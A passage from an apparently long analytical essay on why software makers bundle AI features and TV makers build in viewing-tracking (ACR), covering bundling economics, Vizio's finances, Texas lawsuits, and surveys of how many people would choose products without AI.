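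The effect grows with the number of items in the bundle. Suppose each person values a digital item at anywhere from $0 to $10, with every value equally likely. The best price is $5, half of people buy, and a hundred items sold separately bring in $250 a person on average. But someone who finds some of the items worthless will like others, so most people value all hundred together at close to $500. If the bundle is priced at $450, about 96% of people buy it, which brings in about $430 a person. Bakos and Brynjolfsson proved that if tastes for the items are unrelated and copies cost nothing to make, adding more items brings the seller's profit closer to the full value of the bundle and shrinks the buyers' benefit per item towards zero.

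They also calculated when serving costs make bundling less profitable than selling the items separately. If values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, this happens to a very large bundle once each item costs more than 41% of that maximum to supply. If 99% of people have no use for any given item, the limit falls to 0.41%. So a feature that few people want, but that costs money for every customer, is poorly suited to bundling. Generative AI only partly fits that description, because a customer who never opens it costs the seller very little. The costly customers are those who use the AI because it is included but would not pay what it costs to supply.

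A seller can deal with those customers by charging for heavy use. Millward reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default from 1 December 2026 for some services under the Copilot licences it sells to small and medium-sized businesses. The default spending limit is 4,000 credits per person a month, and resellers can set it to zero. The AI still included in the basic price then costs less to provide, so the pure bundle becomes profitable again.

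Microsoft has bundled in this way for decades. In the 1990s it built networking, disk compression, faxing and email into Windows after other firms had sold them separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson thought that bundles would last, and in office software they have. Some technologists instead expected the internet to reverse the trend. Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, asked, "Why should you pay for an unused spelling checker?" He imagined people downloading a word processor for the evening.

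The theory has had less testing than its age suggests. *Not Ready for Prime Time* (Kobayashi 2005) surveyed the research on bundling and found mostly theoretical models with restrictive assumptions about monopoly and competition. In the example above, a rival selling a plain suite for $90 could take A away from the bundle. The second calculation examines whether A would leave.

### Captive buyers

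Suppose a seller has N customers, and a share s of them prefer the version without AI. Each sale of that version earns a margin m, and keeping it available costs F a year. If the seller drops it, a share k of the customers who preferred it buy the AI version anyway, at a margin of m + d, and the rest leave.

If the seller keeps it, these customers bring in sNm − F. If the seller drops it, they bring in sNk(m + d). Keeping it is therefore worthwhile only if

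sN[m(1 − k) − kd] ≥ F.

The first term in the brackets is the margin the seller would lose from people who leave, and the second is the extra it would collect from people who stay.

Take a million customers, 20% of whom prefer the plain version, with m at $30 and d at $20.

| Share of the 200,000 who would stay (k) | Yearly gain from keeping the plain version, before its cost F |
|---|---|
| 0 | $6 million |
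| 0.25 | $3.5 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million |
| 0.6 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | A loss of $3 million |

If half the customers would stay without the plain version, the seller will keep it as long as doing so costs no more than $1 million a year. If 90% would stay, the seller will drop it even if keeping it costs nothing.

The number of customers who object to the AI affects how much the seller gains or loses by keeping the plain version, but not whether it gains or loses. At k = 0.9, doubling the objectors to 40% of customers would double the loss to $6 million, so wider dislike of the AI would give the seller more reason to impose it. The share of objectors who would leave can matter more than their number. If only 5% of customers preferred the plain version but nine in ten of them would go elsewhere, keeping it would be worth $1.25 million, more than if 20% preferred it and half of them would stay.

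The calculation covers only one year, although customers who stay at first may leave when a contract ends or a rival improves. It assumes that customers who leave don't lead others to leave. It also assumes that everyone who is content with the AI keeps paying for it, which favors keeping the plain version. If a tenth of the other 800,000 customers moved to the plain version to save money, the seller would lose another $1.6 million, enough to eliminate the gain at k = 0.5.

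A seller in this position would like to offer the plain version only to people about to leave. With k at 0.9, that means 20,000 people and $600,000 a year, with no loss on the 180,000 who stay. Microsoft's Classic plan in Australia worked this way, whatever the motive, because it appeared only once a subscriber started to cancel. Hiding Classic would have gained Microsoft almost nothing if hardly anyone had wanted it, so the arrangement makes most sense if many subscribers would have chosen the plan on seeing it and would otherwise have stayed and paid. "Despite many wanting it" is therefore the likelier answer for household office software.

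People often stay with office software because of other people's files. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) studies what users in the 1990s called forced upgrades. A new version of a word processor could read old files, but the old version could not read new ones, so people bought the upgrade to open what colleagues sent them. Suppose four-fifths of users own the old version and would each spend $10 worth of time learning the new one, while its improvements are worth $5 to every user. Averaged over all users, the upgrade takes $8 worth of learning time and brings a $5 benefit, so it does more harm than good. The seller still releases it, because new customers will pay more for the better version.

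Ellison and Fudenberg showed that a seller may release an upgrade even when buyers expect it and therefore pay less for the original program. Once the first customers have paid, the seller still gains by selling the upgrade to newcomers, even if it would have done better overall by committing never to release one. They also point out that a monopolist's revenue depends on the customer who is only just willing to buy, so the seller may ignore harm to more committed customers. AI features seldom make files unreadable, but sellers add them to programs that people already cannot easily leave.

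### Minority tastes and fixed costs

A seller can also drop the version without AI because too few people want it to cover the cost of making it, even if all of them would leave the seller once it was gone. The economist Joel Waldfogel examines this problem in general in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), where he disputes the common belief that markets, unlike governments, give people what they want regardless of what others want. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of the book, the belief is wrong when a product has large fixed costs and groups of people have different tastes. Companies then serve the large groups, and Waldfogel calls the people left over "preference minorities".

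The evidence comes mainly from American radio and newspapers. Black and white listeners prefer very different stations. Cities with larger Black populations can support more stations that suit Black listeners, and a higher share of Black people there listen to radio. The size of the white population doesn't affect that share. But most cities have one main newspaper, and Black residents are less likely to subscribe where there are more white residents for the paper to cater to. AI could affect software in the same way. If a company rebuilds its program around customers who like AI, its other customers end up with a product that suits them less than it would if the customers who like AI didn't exist.

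Critics have objected mostly to the word "tyranny". *Waldfogel's "Tyranny of the Market"* (2007), a post on the economics blog Organizations and Markets, argues that a voter on the losing side has to pay through taxes for what the majority chose, whereas a shopper who cannot find a blue tie is not forced to buy a red one. This argument is fair for ties but less convincing for a captive buyer of office software, who ends up paying for the majority's choice even though no law requires it.

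A more practical objection is that technology keeps shrinking the problem. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) praised Waldfogel's book on fixed costs but found it too pessimistic, and suggested starting with satellite radio instead of the scarcity of stations in thinly populated areas. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that a new car model has very high fixed costs but a website has low ones, which is why millions of websites serve tiny audiences. Waldfogel agrees that larger markets and cheaper customisation help, but says they can also make a product suit its old customers less, as when Hollywood turned to action films because they sell well abroad.

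Whether a software company should keep a version without AI depends largely on how many customers it has. Suppose 1% of customers would leave without the plain version, each is worth $30 a year, and the version costs $1 million a year to maintain. A company with a million customers would earn $300,000 from that 1% and should drop the version. A company with 100 million customers would earn $30 million and should keep it. Fixed costs are therefore a believable reason for a small firm to sell only the AI version, but a poor one for Microsoft or Google. Microsoft has also shown that it can sell its suite without a major part. After a European Commission investigation, it separated the Teams meeting program from Microsoft 365 worldwide in 2024, according to Channel Dive. However, Teams is a separate program and probably easier to remove than AI features spread through Word and Excel.

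### Making the plain version worse on purpose

Sometimes a company keeps a cheaper version but deliberately spoils it. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, argued that manufacturers do this to charge different customers different prices. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, describes two DVD players made by Sharp. The cheaper one could play European discs on an American television, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the button for this, and enthusiasts cut a hole to reach it. McAfee also sent packages to four American destinations by FedEx's next-day and second-day services. Three of the second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled overnight.

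Selling a plain version alongside the AI version can be good for customers. Suppose a business would pay $150 for a suite with AI and $80 for one without, a household would pay $60 and $55, and neither version costs anything to serve. If the seller offers only the AI version, it should charge $150 and sell only to the business. If it adds a plain version at $55, it has to lower the AI version to $125, or the business will buy the plain one. The seller makes $180 instead of $150, the business saves $25, and the household gets a suite. If the seller charges a dollar less for each version, all three are better off than with the AI version alone. Deneckere and McAfee pointed out this possibility.

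Selling two versions works because the AI matters far more to the business than to the other buyer. If losing the AI halved the value of the suite for both buyers, to $75 and $30, selling two versions would bring in only $135, and the seller would go back to one version at $150. McAfee proved more generally that selling the worse version never pays when both versions cost the same to supply and every buyer values the worse one at the same fraction of the better one.

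We should therefore expect sellers to keep a version without AI where the customers who pay most also care most about AI. Google used to sell Gemini to businesses as an expensive add-on, which fits this pattern well. Its later decision to include Gemini in every Business plan would fit if ordinary customers had come to value AI nearly as much as the highest-paying customers, in proportion to what they pay, or if Google had decided that few customers would leave.

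The theory explains Microsoft's Windows XP better than its Office 2003. McAfee thought that Windows XP Home was well designed as an inferior version, since it left out networking functions that companies needed and households did not. But the standard edition of Office 2003 included PowerPoint, a business program, and left out Publisher, which families might have used for school announcements.

### Showing investors that people use AI

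Executives of listed companies also have to persuade investors that customers use the AI they are paying to build. On an earnings call in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. According to Millward, the company gave no new total. Nadella also said that thousands of organisations used E7, a recent licence that combines Copilot with security products and other software, and the finance chief, Amy Hood, said it had millions of paid seats. That figure would include seats bought by firms that wanted E7 for its security products.

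This kind of reporting can change whether a seller keeps the plain version. In the captive-buyer calculation, suppose managers value each additional AI customer at $10 a year beyond what that customer pays, because the number of AI customers impresses investors. That raises d from $20 to $30. With half the objectors staying, the gain from keeping the plain version falls from $1 million to zero. Extra revenue, such as usage charges on office software or advertising on televisions, has the same effect.

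Justin Etkin, a co-founder of the procurement-software company Tropic, told CFO Dive that some vendors move customers onto packages containing AI without letting them refuse, then call the result "growth driven by AI". Tropic found that prices of AI-enabled software had risen by 20% to 37%. It sells tools for negotiating with vendors, so it has an interest in customers feeling overcharged, but his complaint is consistent with what some vendors say about use. Convective's *Why Nobody's Using the AI Features You Shipped* cites a Banyan Software survey of more than 260 founders and chief executives of specialist software companies, in which 51% said that fewer than one in four customers used the AI features they had shipped. Convective sells AI consulting, so it also has a commercial interest in repeating the figure.

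Sellers have an incentive to drop the version without AI, but this evidence does not establish that any company did so for that reason. Microsoft's strongest figure is for daily users, which bundling alone cannot produce because people still have to open Copilot. A seller can much more easily raise its counts of seats and "AI customers" by changing what a package contains.

### What data would tell the explanations apart

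Renewal figures are the easiest to get but the least useful, because a subscriber who renews at a higher price may like the AI, not care about it, or be unable to leave. Two other figures would separate these cases. The first is the share of customers who choose the version without AI when the seller shows both versions and their prices side by side. The second is the share of those customers who stay after the seller drops that version. If the first figure is tiny, the seller dropped the version because few people wanted it. If both are large, many customers wanted it and stayed only because they couldn't leave.

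A company could run a trial to measure how many subscribers would choose a plan without AI and how many would cancel if they lost it. It would show the plan on the renewal page to a random group of subscribers, later withdraw it from half of those who chose it, and compare cancellations between the two halves. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask whether the company had already done this.

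To test the bundling explanation, an investigator would need to know how many customers would pay a small sum for the AI. Google's sales records from before 2025 would be of limited help, because they show how many Workspace customers bought Gemini at about $20 a month, and someone who refused that price might have paid $2. To test the fixed-cost explanation, an investigator would need the seller's engineering accounts, and could also check whether small companies drop their versions without AI sooner than large ones. If reporting to investors matters, listed companies should drop them sooner than similar private ones.

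Some of the best data for Microsoft 365 probably exist already, since Microsoft must know what share of Australian subscribers accepted its offer of Classic and a refund. That share would be an imperfect measure, because some people ignore email and others would take a refund without minding Copilot. It would also combine subscribers who paid the higher price because they knew of no cheaper plan with those who disliked the change but were unwilling to leave Word. To separate these groups, Microsoft would have to ask those who accepted whether they would have cancelled without a Classic plan.

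## Smart televisions and the disappearance of the plain set

Few buyers had asked for automatic content recognition (ACR), which identifies what is on a television's screen, but makers were building it in long before Microsoft put Copilot in Word. LG added it to its sets in 2013 and Vizio in 2014, according to *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft needs subscribers to pay more for Copilot, whereas television makers earn money from ACR through advertisers and can profit from it even if no owner values it. The plain set, with a screen, a tuner and sockets but no internet software, has almost vanished from shops.

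### How a television recognises a programme

The television starts by sampling the picture or the sound. The Texas complaint against Samsung describes a sample every 500 milliseconds, and the one against LG alleges a sample every 10 milliseconds, according to iClarified (2026). Software then turns each sample into a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content. Two televisions showing the same moment of the same film should produce matching codes.

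The set sends these codes over the internet in batches. Anselmi and colleagues saw an LG set send a batch every 15 seconds and a Samsung set send one every minute. At the stated rates, those batches would contain 1,500 and 120 samples respectively. A server compares the codes with a library of films, advertisements and live broadcasts. If it finds a match, the company knows what the household is watching.

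The match is worth money only if it can be linked to a home. Signing in or out of an account did not change the traffic, so Anselmi and colleagues suspect that the link is the television's advertising number or its internet address. The company can then sort homes into groups, such as those that watch a lot of football, and charge advertisers to reach them. Texas alleges that makers also infer people's politics, religion, health and sexual orientation.

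The parties disagree about whether ACR involves pictures. TechSpot quoted the Texas attorney general's claim that ACR can capture "screenshots". Samsung denies capturing or storing screenshots, and LG says it fingerprints only sound, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), an article by the Taiwan-based group anoni.net about reporting in The Verge. But Samsung's privacy policy for Taiwan says its sets transfer "video snippets or TV tuner information". The dispute matters less than it seems, because a list of everything a household has watched can be revealing even without pictures.

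The term "AI" also fits ACR poorly. ACR compares a code with a database, which is more like looking up a number in a phone book, and it fails if the programme is not in the database. Companies are more likely to use learned models afterwards, to predict what a household will buy or recommend what to watch next. LG's menus list "AI recommendation" separately from the agreement on viewing information. The term fits Microsoft's Recall better, since Recall saves images of a computer's screen and analyses them with AI. Zubair Shafiq, who worked on the 2024 study, described Recall to UC Davis as "ACR supercharged by AI".

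### Whether refusing works

Anselmi and colleagues tested one Samsung and one LG model in the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran each set for an hour at a time in six situations, recorded its internet traffic, and measured how much it exchanged with servers whose names contained "acr". The traffic was encrypted, so they could judge only from its amount and timing. The British figures show in which situations ACR was most active.

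| What the set was showing for an hour | LG, kilobytes exchanged | Samsung, kilobytes exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcast channel | 4,760 | 441 |
| A laptop or games console plugged in by HDMI cable | 4,297 | 205 |
| The maker's own streaming channels | 263 | 9 |
| Netflix or YouTube in the set's own app | 264 | 9 |

The Samsung column covers only the server that the researchers thought received fingerprints. Results in the United States were similar, except that the makers' own streaming channels produced about as much traffic as broadcasts. The researchers guessed that contracts with programme suppliers explained the difference, though privacy law also differs between the two countries. The HDMI result is the most troubling for anyone trying to avoid the feature, because a television used only as a laptop screen still sent data to its maker.

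All of this traffic stopped, in both countries and on both sets, when the researchers turned off every advertising and tracking option they could find. This meant changing 11 settings on the LG and six on the Samsung.

Later tests were less reassuring. *Watching the Watchers* (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027), a Northeastern University study due to appear in a privacy conference's proceedings next year, covered 12 televisions. According to the study's website, their eight operating systems run about 95% of American smart sets, and the team carried out 5,943 automated experiments. Most sets stopped contacting suspected ACR servers after an opt-out. On the Samsung the traffic fell but continued, and on the Vizio the opt-out made no difference. Vizio said the traffic was routine diagnostic data, but the researchers could not verify this because the traffic was encrypted.

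*Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that opting out worked on a Samsung, a Sony and an LG in tests by the review site RTINGS. But the graph RTINGS published for the Samsung shows traffic during Netflix, when ACR is mostly inactive anyway, so it doesn't rule out the Northeastern result. On the other seven televisions, RTINGS could not tell ACR traffic apart from the rest.

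Owners who turn ACR off must trust the maker, because even specialists often cannot confirm that it has stopped. A set without the software would not require that trust. The data can also leak. The Northeastern team found a flaw in Vidaa, the system on some Hisense and Toshiba sets, that let them collect viewing data from more than a million televisions in three hours. Vidaa has since added a login requirement.

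Many owners never reach the setting that turns off automatic content recognition (ACR). The Markup's *Your Smart TV Knows What You're Watching* (2023) counted between 10 and 37 clicks to turn it off on a Samsung. Each maker has its own name for the feature, and few people would guess that TCL's "Interactive Service" or Hisense's "Enhanced Viewing Service" records what they watch. On a Roku set, RTINGS first found the disclosure in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the voice remote. ACR also has no icon to alert owners, whereas LG's customers could see the Copilot icon and complain about it.

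### Profit from the set and profit from the viewer

Vizio, an American maker of mostly inexpensive televisions, reported the two kinds of profit separately before Walmart bought it for $2.3 billion. These are its figures for July to September 2024. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of a product, before overheads such as research are subtracted.

| Part of the business | Revenue | Gross profit |
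|---|---|---|
| Televisions and other devices | $247.7 million | A loss of $6.7 million |
| Advertising, data and services | $197.0 million | $115.8 million |

Vizio shipped about a million televisions in those three months, according to iTiger's *VIZIO (VZIO) Reports Q3 Earnings*. It therefore lost roughly $7 on each and made all its gross profit from people who already had one. Walmart's price for Vizio equals about $120 for each of its 19.1 million active accounts.

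Roku depends on its viewers at least as heavily. Of its $1.35 billion in revenue from April to June 2026, $1.22 billion came from advertising and subscriptions, according to Advanced Television's *Roku Q2 revenue up 22% YoY* (2026). Gross profit was $674 million, and devices could have supplied only $130 million of that even if they had cost nothing to make. In the next quarter, Roku's advertising revenue rose 23% to $727 million, according to Rijo's *Roku ad revenue gains 23% to $727m as average impression price drops* (2026). The average price of an advertisement fell 7%, so the growth came from showing viewers a third more advertisements.

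Vizio's financial statements allow a rough estimate of what a plain set would have to cost. Each customer account brought in $37.17 a year. If 59% of that was gross profit, as it was for the services business as a whole, Vizio made about $22 a year from each account, or about $110 over five years and $150 over seven. Vizio received about $248 for each television it shipped, assuming all its device revenue came from televisions. To earn as much from a set that brought in nothing after the sale, it would have had to charge $360 to $400, or 44% to 62% more, before the shop added its margin.

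This is the price of giving up all advertising and services, not just tracking. A set could show advertisements without tracking what its owner watches, although advertisers would pay less for them. If a third of the profit depended on viewing data, which is only a guess, a set with advertisements but no tracking would cost about $36 to $51 more. A maker that left out the smart functions entirely would save a little on processors and software updates.

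The estimate helps explain why the plain set disappeared. At Vizio's prices, a plain set loses money on every sale, so Vizio would not want to offer one at the same price even to keep buyers who would otherwise go to a rival. It would have to charge more for a television that does less, and shoppers comparing prices would see a worse deal.

Defenders of the market can fairly reply that buyers got lower prices in return. Vizio sold its televisions below cost, which suggests that competition passed much of the advertising money on to customers. A household that doesn't mind tracking has saved perhaps $100. This argument is weaker for expensive models. Some buyers of a $2,000 television would surely pay another $150, less than 8% of the price, for a set without ACR, but makers put ACR in their best sets too.

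Plain sets disappeared partly because of tracking and partly because most people want Netflix without a separate box. But a television can have apps without automatic content recognition (ACR). Apple says its Apple TV 4K streaming box does not use ACR, and Google says its television software does not use ACR to capture on-screen video, although a manufacturer may add its own. If demand for apps were the whole explanation, sets with apps but no ACR should be common.

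### What a household can still buy

Plain televisions are hard to find, even for people who study the subject. Shafiq told UC Davis that he was looking for one and added, "Let me know if you can find one." Karl Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, said in September 2026 that he had spent years wanting one "to no avail".

A computer monitor does much the same job on a desk, but most are small for a living room, and many have no tuner, remote control or decent speakers. Monitors are also starting to have the same problems as smart televisions. Bode described LG monitors that installed an app on connected computers, and the app then showed advertisements for McAfee's antivirus software. Some monitors now run the same operating system as a smart television.

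Companies also sell large displays for shops and meeting rooms. These are built to run all day, often lack a tuner, and usually cost more than a household television of the same size. Some have smart software, so a buyer still has to check.

The cheapest option is to buy a smart television and keep it offline. RTINGS could disconnect every set it tested after setup and use it as a screen for other devices. The set costs the same, and its maker receives no data about what is watched on it. However, the owner has paid for apps that no longer work and needs another device to stream anything. Most streaming boxes come from companies that also make money from advertising and viewing data, so the household may just be giving its data to a different company. RTINGS thought Apple's box was better than the others in this respect, but that it still collected some data.

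Getting a new set to work offline can be awkward. The Roku that RTINGS tested needed an internet connection and an account before it could be used. One Hisense model required a Google account, while a Sony and a TCL offered a "basic TV" mode without one. On the Vizio, anyone who refused to share viewing data could use the sockets but not the apps, and withdrawing consent later meant resetting the television.

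When an owner never connects a Vizio television to the internet, the company has sold it at a loss and earns nothing more from it. Makers can tolerate this while few buyers keep their sets offline. If a fifth did, makers would have good reason to raise prices or to require every set to go online before it worked.

### The Vizio and Texas cases

In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey took the first American regulatory action against ACR, in a case against Vizio. The company had collected viewing data from 11 million televisions with ACR on by default, and had added the feature to older models by remote update, according to InternetUA's *Смарт-телевізори стежать за тим, що ви дивитеся* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American article. Vizio paid $2.2 million, or 20 cents a set, and had to get clear consent from then on. By 2024 its advertising and services business was making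 $2.2 million in gross profit every two days.

On 15 December 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The complaint against Samsung alleged that the company collected data, that unclear screens steered people into accepting automatic content recognition (ACR) during setup, and that scattered menus made it hard to refuse later, according to State AG Report's *Texas AG Strikes Samsung Deal over Smart TV Data Collection*.

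Within days, Paxton won a temporary order barring Hisense from collecting or selling Texans' ACR data while the case continued, according to Willkie (2025). Paxton's office announced a similar order against Samsung on 6 January 2026 as a "major victory", but the court set it aside one day after issuing it.

Samsung settled on 26 February, agreeing to get express consent from Texans before collecting ACR data and to add clearer consent screens to its televisions, while denying that it had broken the law. FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* points out that the agreement "doesn't ban or disable the software". LG settled on 11 May. It must ask for consent when it explains the data collection or immediately afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit* (2026), and must provide a simple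 way to opt out.

The Texas cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still running in July. Sony also faces a proposed class action in California, where a federal judge recently dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims but let two others proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*.

The pressure may have changed the default settings. Anselmi and colleagues described ACR as on by default when an owner set up a television in 2024. In November 2026, Samsung, LG and Amazon all told The Verge that it was off unless the user turned it on, and Roku said the same of its American sets. This would be a large improvement for people who never open the settings menu. But RTINGS had found two data-collection settings on by default on an Amazon television in July, so the companies' answers may not cover every setting or every set already in use.

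Neither settlement gives Texans the right to buy a television without the software. A buyer who refuses consent gets the same set at the same price as one who agrees, with the same advertisements on its home screen. The maker still has a reason to sell only smart sets, because much of the money they bring in doesn't depend on ACR. According to its policy, Roku still collects data about what people stream after they turn ACR off.

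Vizio's history suggests that a consent rule can leave buyers with a worse choice. Nine years after Vizio had to start asking permission to track viewers, those who refuse lose the apps. A rule against withholding apps would help most households more than a plain set would, because they could keep Netflix and refuse the tracking.

A Portuguese consumer group, Citizens Voice, has asked the courts to investigate LG and is calling for several smart televisions to be taken off the market, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*. LG denies the accusations. If the group succeeded, shops would have fewer smart televisions to sell, but manufacturers would still not have to make plain ones.

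## How many people would choose the version without AI

A guarantee would hardly affect the use of AI if 1% of customers chose the plain version, but would reduce it substantially if 40% did. There is some evidence for both numbers. About 1% of Firefox users have turned off all the AI in their browser, while 42% of British adults say they deliberately limit how much AI they use. The figures differ so much partly because people faced different questions and different prices, and hardly any of them had to choose between two versions of the same product.

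### What people say they want

The 42% comes from King's College London's June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults. People who limit their use of AI may still want some of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes but writes their own letters, for example, might be annoyed to lose the recipes. The most common reason people gave was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%). People in the first group might accept AI that never sent their data elsewhere, so the second group are more obvious customers for a version without AI.

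The 70% who thought AI would be difficult or impossible to avoid must include some who don't want to avoid it. Others use AI and regret it. One respondent quoted in Roar News, the college's student newspaper, wrote, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". That person might not buy a version without AI either, because they had concluded that nobody can get by without it.

In another King's College London survey of 2,000 people, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. Yet 43% agreed that they would use AI in future, and only 26% disagreed. So at most just over half of those who would rather avoid AI disagreed that they would use it.

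*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February. In it, 51% said they never use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Of those, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 40% said they were not at all likely to use one in the next year. Those who said they were not at all likely make up about 20% of all adults, a reasonable guess at how many Americans have firmly decided against chatbots.

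Some people who don't use chatbots may not mind an AI button in Word. Pew also asked whether people ever read the AI summaries above search results, and 60% said yes. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Pew published no question about whether people would buy a product without AI.

According to a newspaper report republished by The Lowdown Blog (2025), the market-research firm Parks Associates asked roughly 4,000 Americans whether AI in "a product that you liked" would make them more or less likely to buy it. Of those surveyed, 18% said more likely, 24% said less likely, and 58% said it would make no difference.

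Survey answers depend on the question and the country. When CMR, an Indian research firm, asked people to choose between two smartphones at a similar price, 25% put AI first, 15% put hardware first, and 60% wanted a balance. Many people will choose a compromise if a survey offers one, but a buyer choosing between versions with and without AI doesn't have that option.

### Why reader polls prove little

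The most lopsided result comes from DuckDuckGo, which held a public online vote on AI in January 2026. Of 175,354 votes, 90% were for "NO AI", according to a copy of the results on Feedbagel. But anyone could vote, and the company had no practical way to separate its users from other voters, as TechSpot reported.

A large number of votes doesn't correct for who chose to vote. Suppose only 30% of the people who could have voted opposed AI. If 2.1% of the opponents voted and 0.1% of the others did, the result would still be 90% against. A gap that large is plausible if people who are angry about AI shared the link with each other and people who don't mind AI never heard of the vote. Assuming few people voted twice, the vote shows that DuckDuckGo could find well over 100,000 opponents of AI, but it doesn't show what share of the public opposes AI.

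Smaller polls have the same fault. In one attached to Singh's article on the appeal of products without AI, 64% of 104 readers wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more, but people who open an article like that are not typical phone owners.

Complaints on forums have a similar bias. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. They warn that the posts don't represent public concern, because Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The posts help identify what goes wrong, such as employers adopting AI too early, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would pay to avoid AI.

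### What Firefox users did

Firefox's off switch arrived with version 148 in February 2026 and covers current and future generative AI features, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. In August, Enzor-DeMeo wrote that "almost nobody used" the switch. He reported that about 1% of users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off particular features. Most people found translation useful, and they were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI.

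People turn off features that bother them enough, as many American drivers did with their lane systems, so sellers would have some reason to say that most people don't mind the AI. But a lane system beeps or tugs at the wheel, while a browser's AI can go unnoticed in a menu.

Many users may also not know that the switch exists. To find it, they have to open the menu, then the settings, then a section called "AI Controls", and many people never open a browser's settings.

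Enzor-DeMeo prefers a third explanation, that people value being able to turn the AI off even if they never do. This is convenient for Mozilla, since it lets the company call a feature that few people use a success, but it is still plausible. Shoppers value a shop's returns policy even if they never return anything, and a user who trusts the switch can wait to see whether the AI becomes annoying.

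TechSpot reported that Firefox 148 leaves all AI features off until the user enables them. If so, most people who wanted no AI didn't have to do anything, and the 1% who used the switch were those who also wanted to stop seeing invitations to turn AI on. The figure leaves out anyone who disliked Mozilla's AI plans enough to change browsers before the switch arrived.

Mozilla could test these explanations by telling a random group of users about the switch when they open the browser. If 10% of them then used it, that would mean most objectors had not known about it. If use stayed near 1% but the informed group trusted Firefox more, reassurance would be the better explanation. If neither use nor trust changed, most users probably don't care.

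### What people would pay

In a CNET survey from May 2025, half of American smartphone owners said they would not pay extra for AI features, up from 45% the previous September, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers unwilling to pay for AI features*. Many of them would presumably still accept the features for free, so the number of people who choose a version without AI depends heavily on how much less it costs. Firefox users, for example, save no money by turning off AI.

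In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) help estimate how much a discount would matter. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users of AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for an amount drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. On average, users would need $124.50, but half would do it for about $11. The average is much higher because a minority value AI very highly, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500.

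The economists assumed that the share of users who accept an offer of p dollars follows a curve, which can be written as

share = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^b),

where m is the sum that half of users would accept and b measures how quickly acceptance rises with the money. Their average and median together imply that m is about 11.5 and b about 0.41. At $2 a month, the amount Google added to the Workspace plan, the curve gives 33%. It fits the top of the range less well, predicting that 18% would refuse $500. A curve drawn to match the actual 12% gives 28% at $2. Roughly three in ten AI users, then, say they would give up every AI tool they have for the price of Google's increase.

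Nobody in the study was paid or lost access, and people are often careless with imaginary money. But participants were also considering giving up more than a seller would ask them to. Someone who buys an office suite without AI can still use ChatGPT in a browser, so they should need less compensation. The study also left out people who don't use AI, who would give up nothing by taking the discount. An office suite without AI that cost $2 a month less could plausibly attract more than three in ten customers, provided they saw the offer.

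Some people would refuse AI at any price. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for people, found that those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for an agent. Among those willing to pay, however, trust did not reliably predict the amount. A seller may therefore be unable to win over distrustful customers by cutting the price of its AI, but could keep them by offering a version without it.

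Other people want AI but object to the terms on which they get it. In a choice experiment with users of AI assistants, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) varied the price and privacy terms of each plan independently. Users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their data out of training.

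Better information could also reduce demand for the version without AI. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which 610 people used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalisation. People avoided the AI when they were unsure how likely it was to harm them through their data. On average, they offered to pay slightly more than the theoretical value of a label that revealed whether an AI system was safe. Some of the 29% who cited privacy in the King's survey might drop their objection if they could check what happens to their data.

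It is less clear whether the word "AI" puts people off by itself. In an early experiment, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) found that people were less willing to buy a smart television when its description included "artificial intelligence", according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. But in *Creative destruction* (2026), people who tried games designed by humans and by AI would pay more for the AI-designed games, even when told who had designed them. People may dislike the label on a product they have only read about, but stop minding it once they have tried the product. This study tested only what people think of things AI has made, though, and someone who enjoys an AI-designed game may still not want AI in their email.

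### Hidden switches and forced choices

Sellers also influence this choice through design. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps over four months from September 2024. They took examples from their own software, from friends and colleagues, and from public appeals on the social network Mastodon, and included only products that had previously worked without generative AI. They sorted the examples by how each company encouraged people to use AI.

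| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving AI the best position | AI commands fill nearly a third of a toolbar in Notion, a note-taking program |
| Exempting AI from the usual rules | Snapchat's assistant stays above the user's conversations and cannot be removed |
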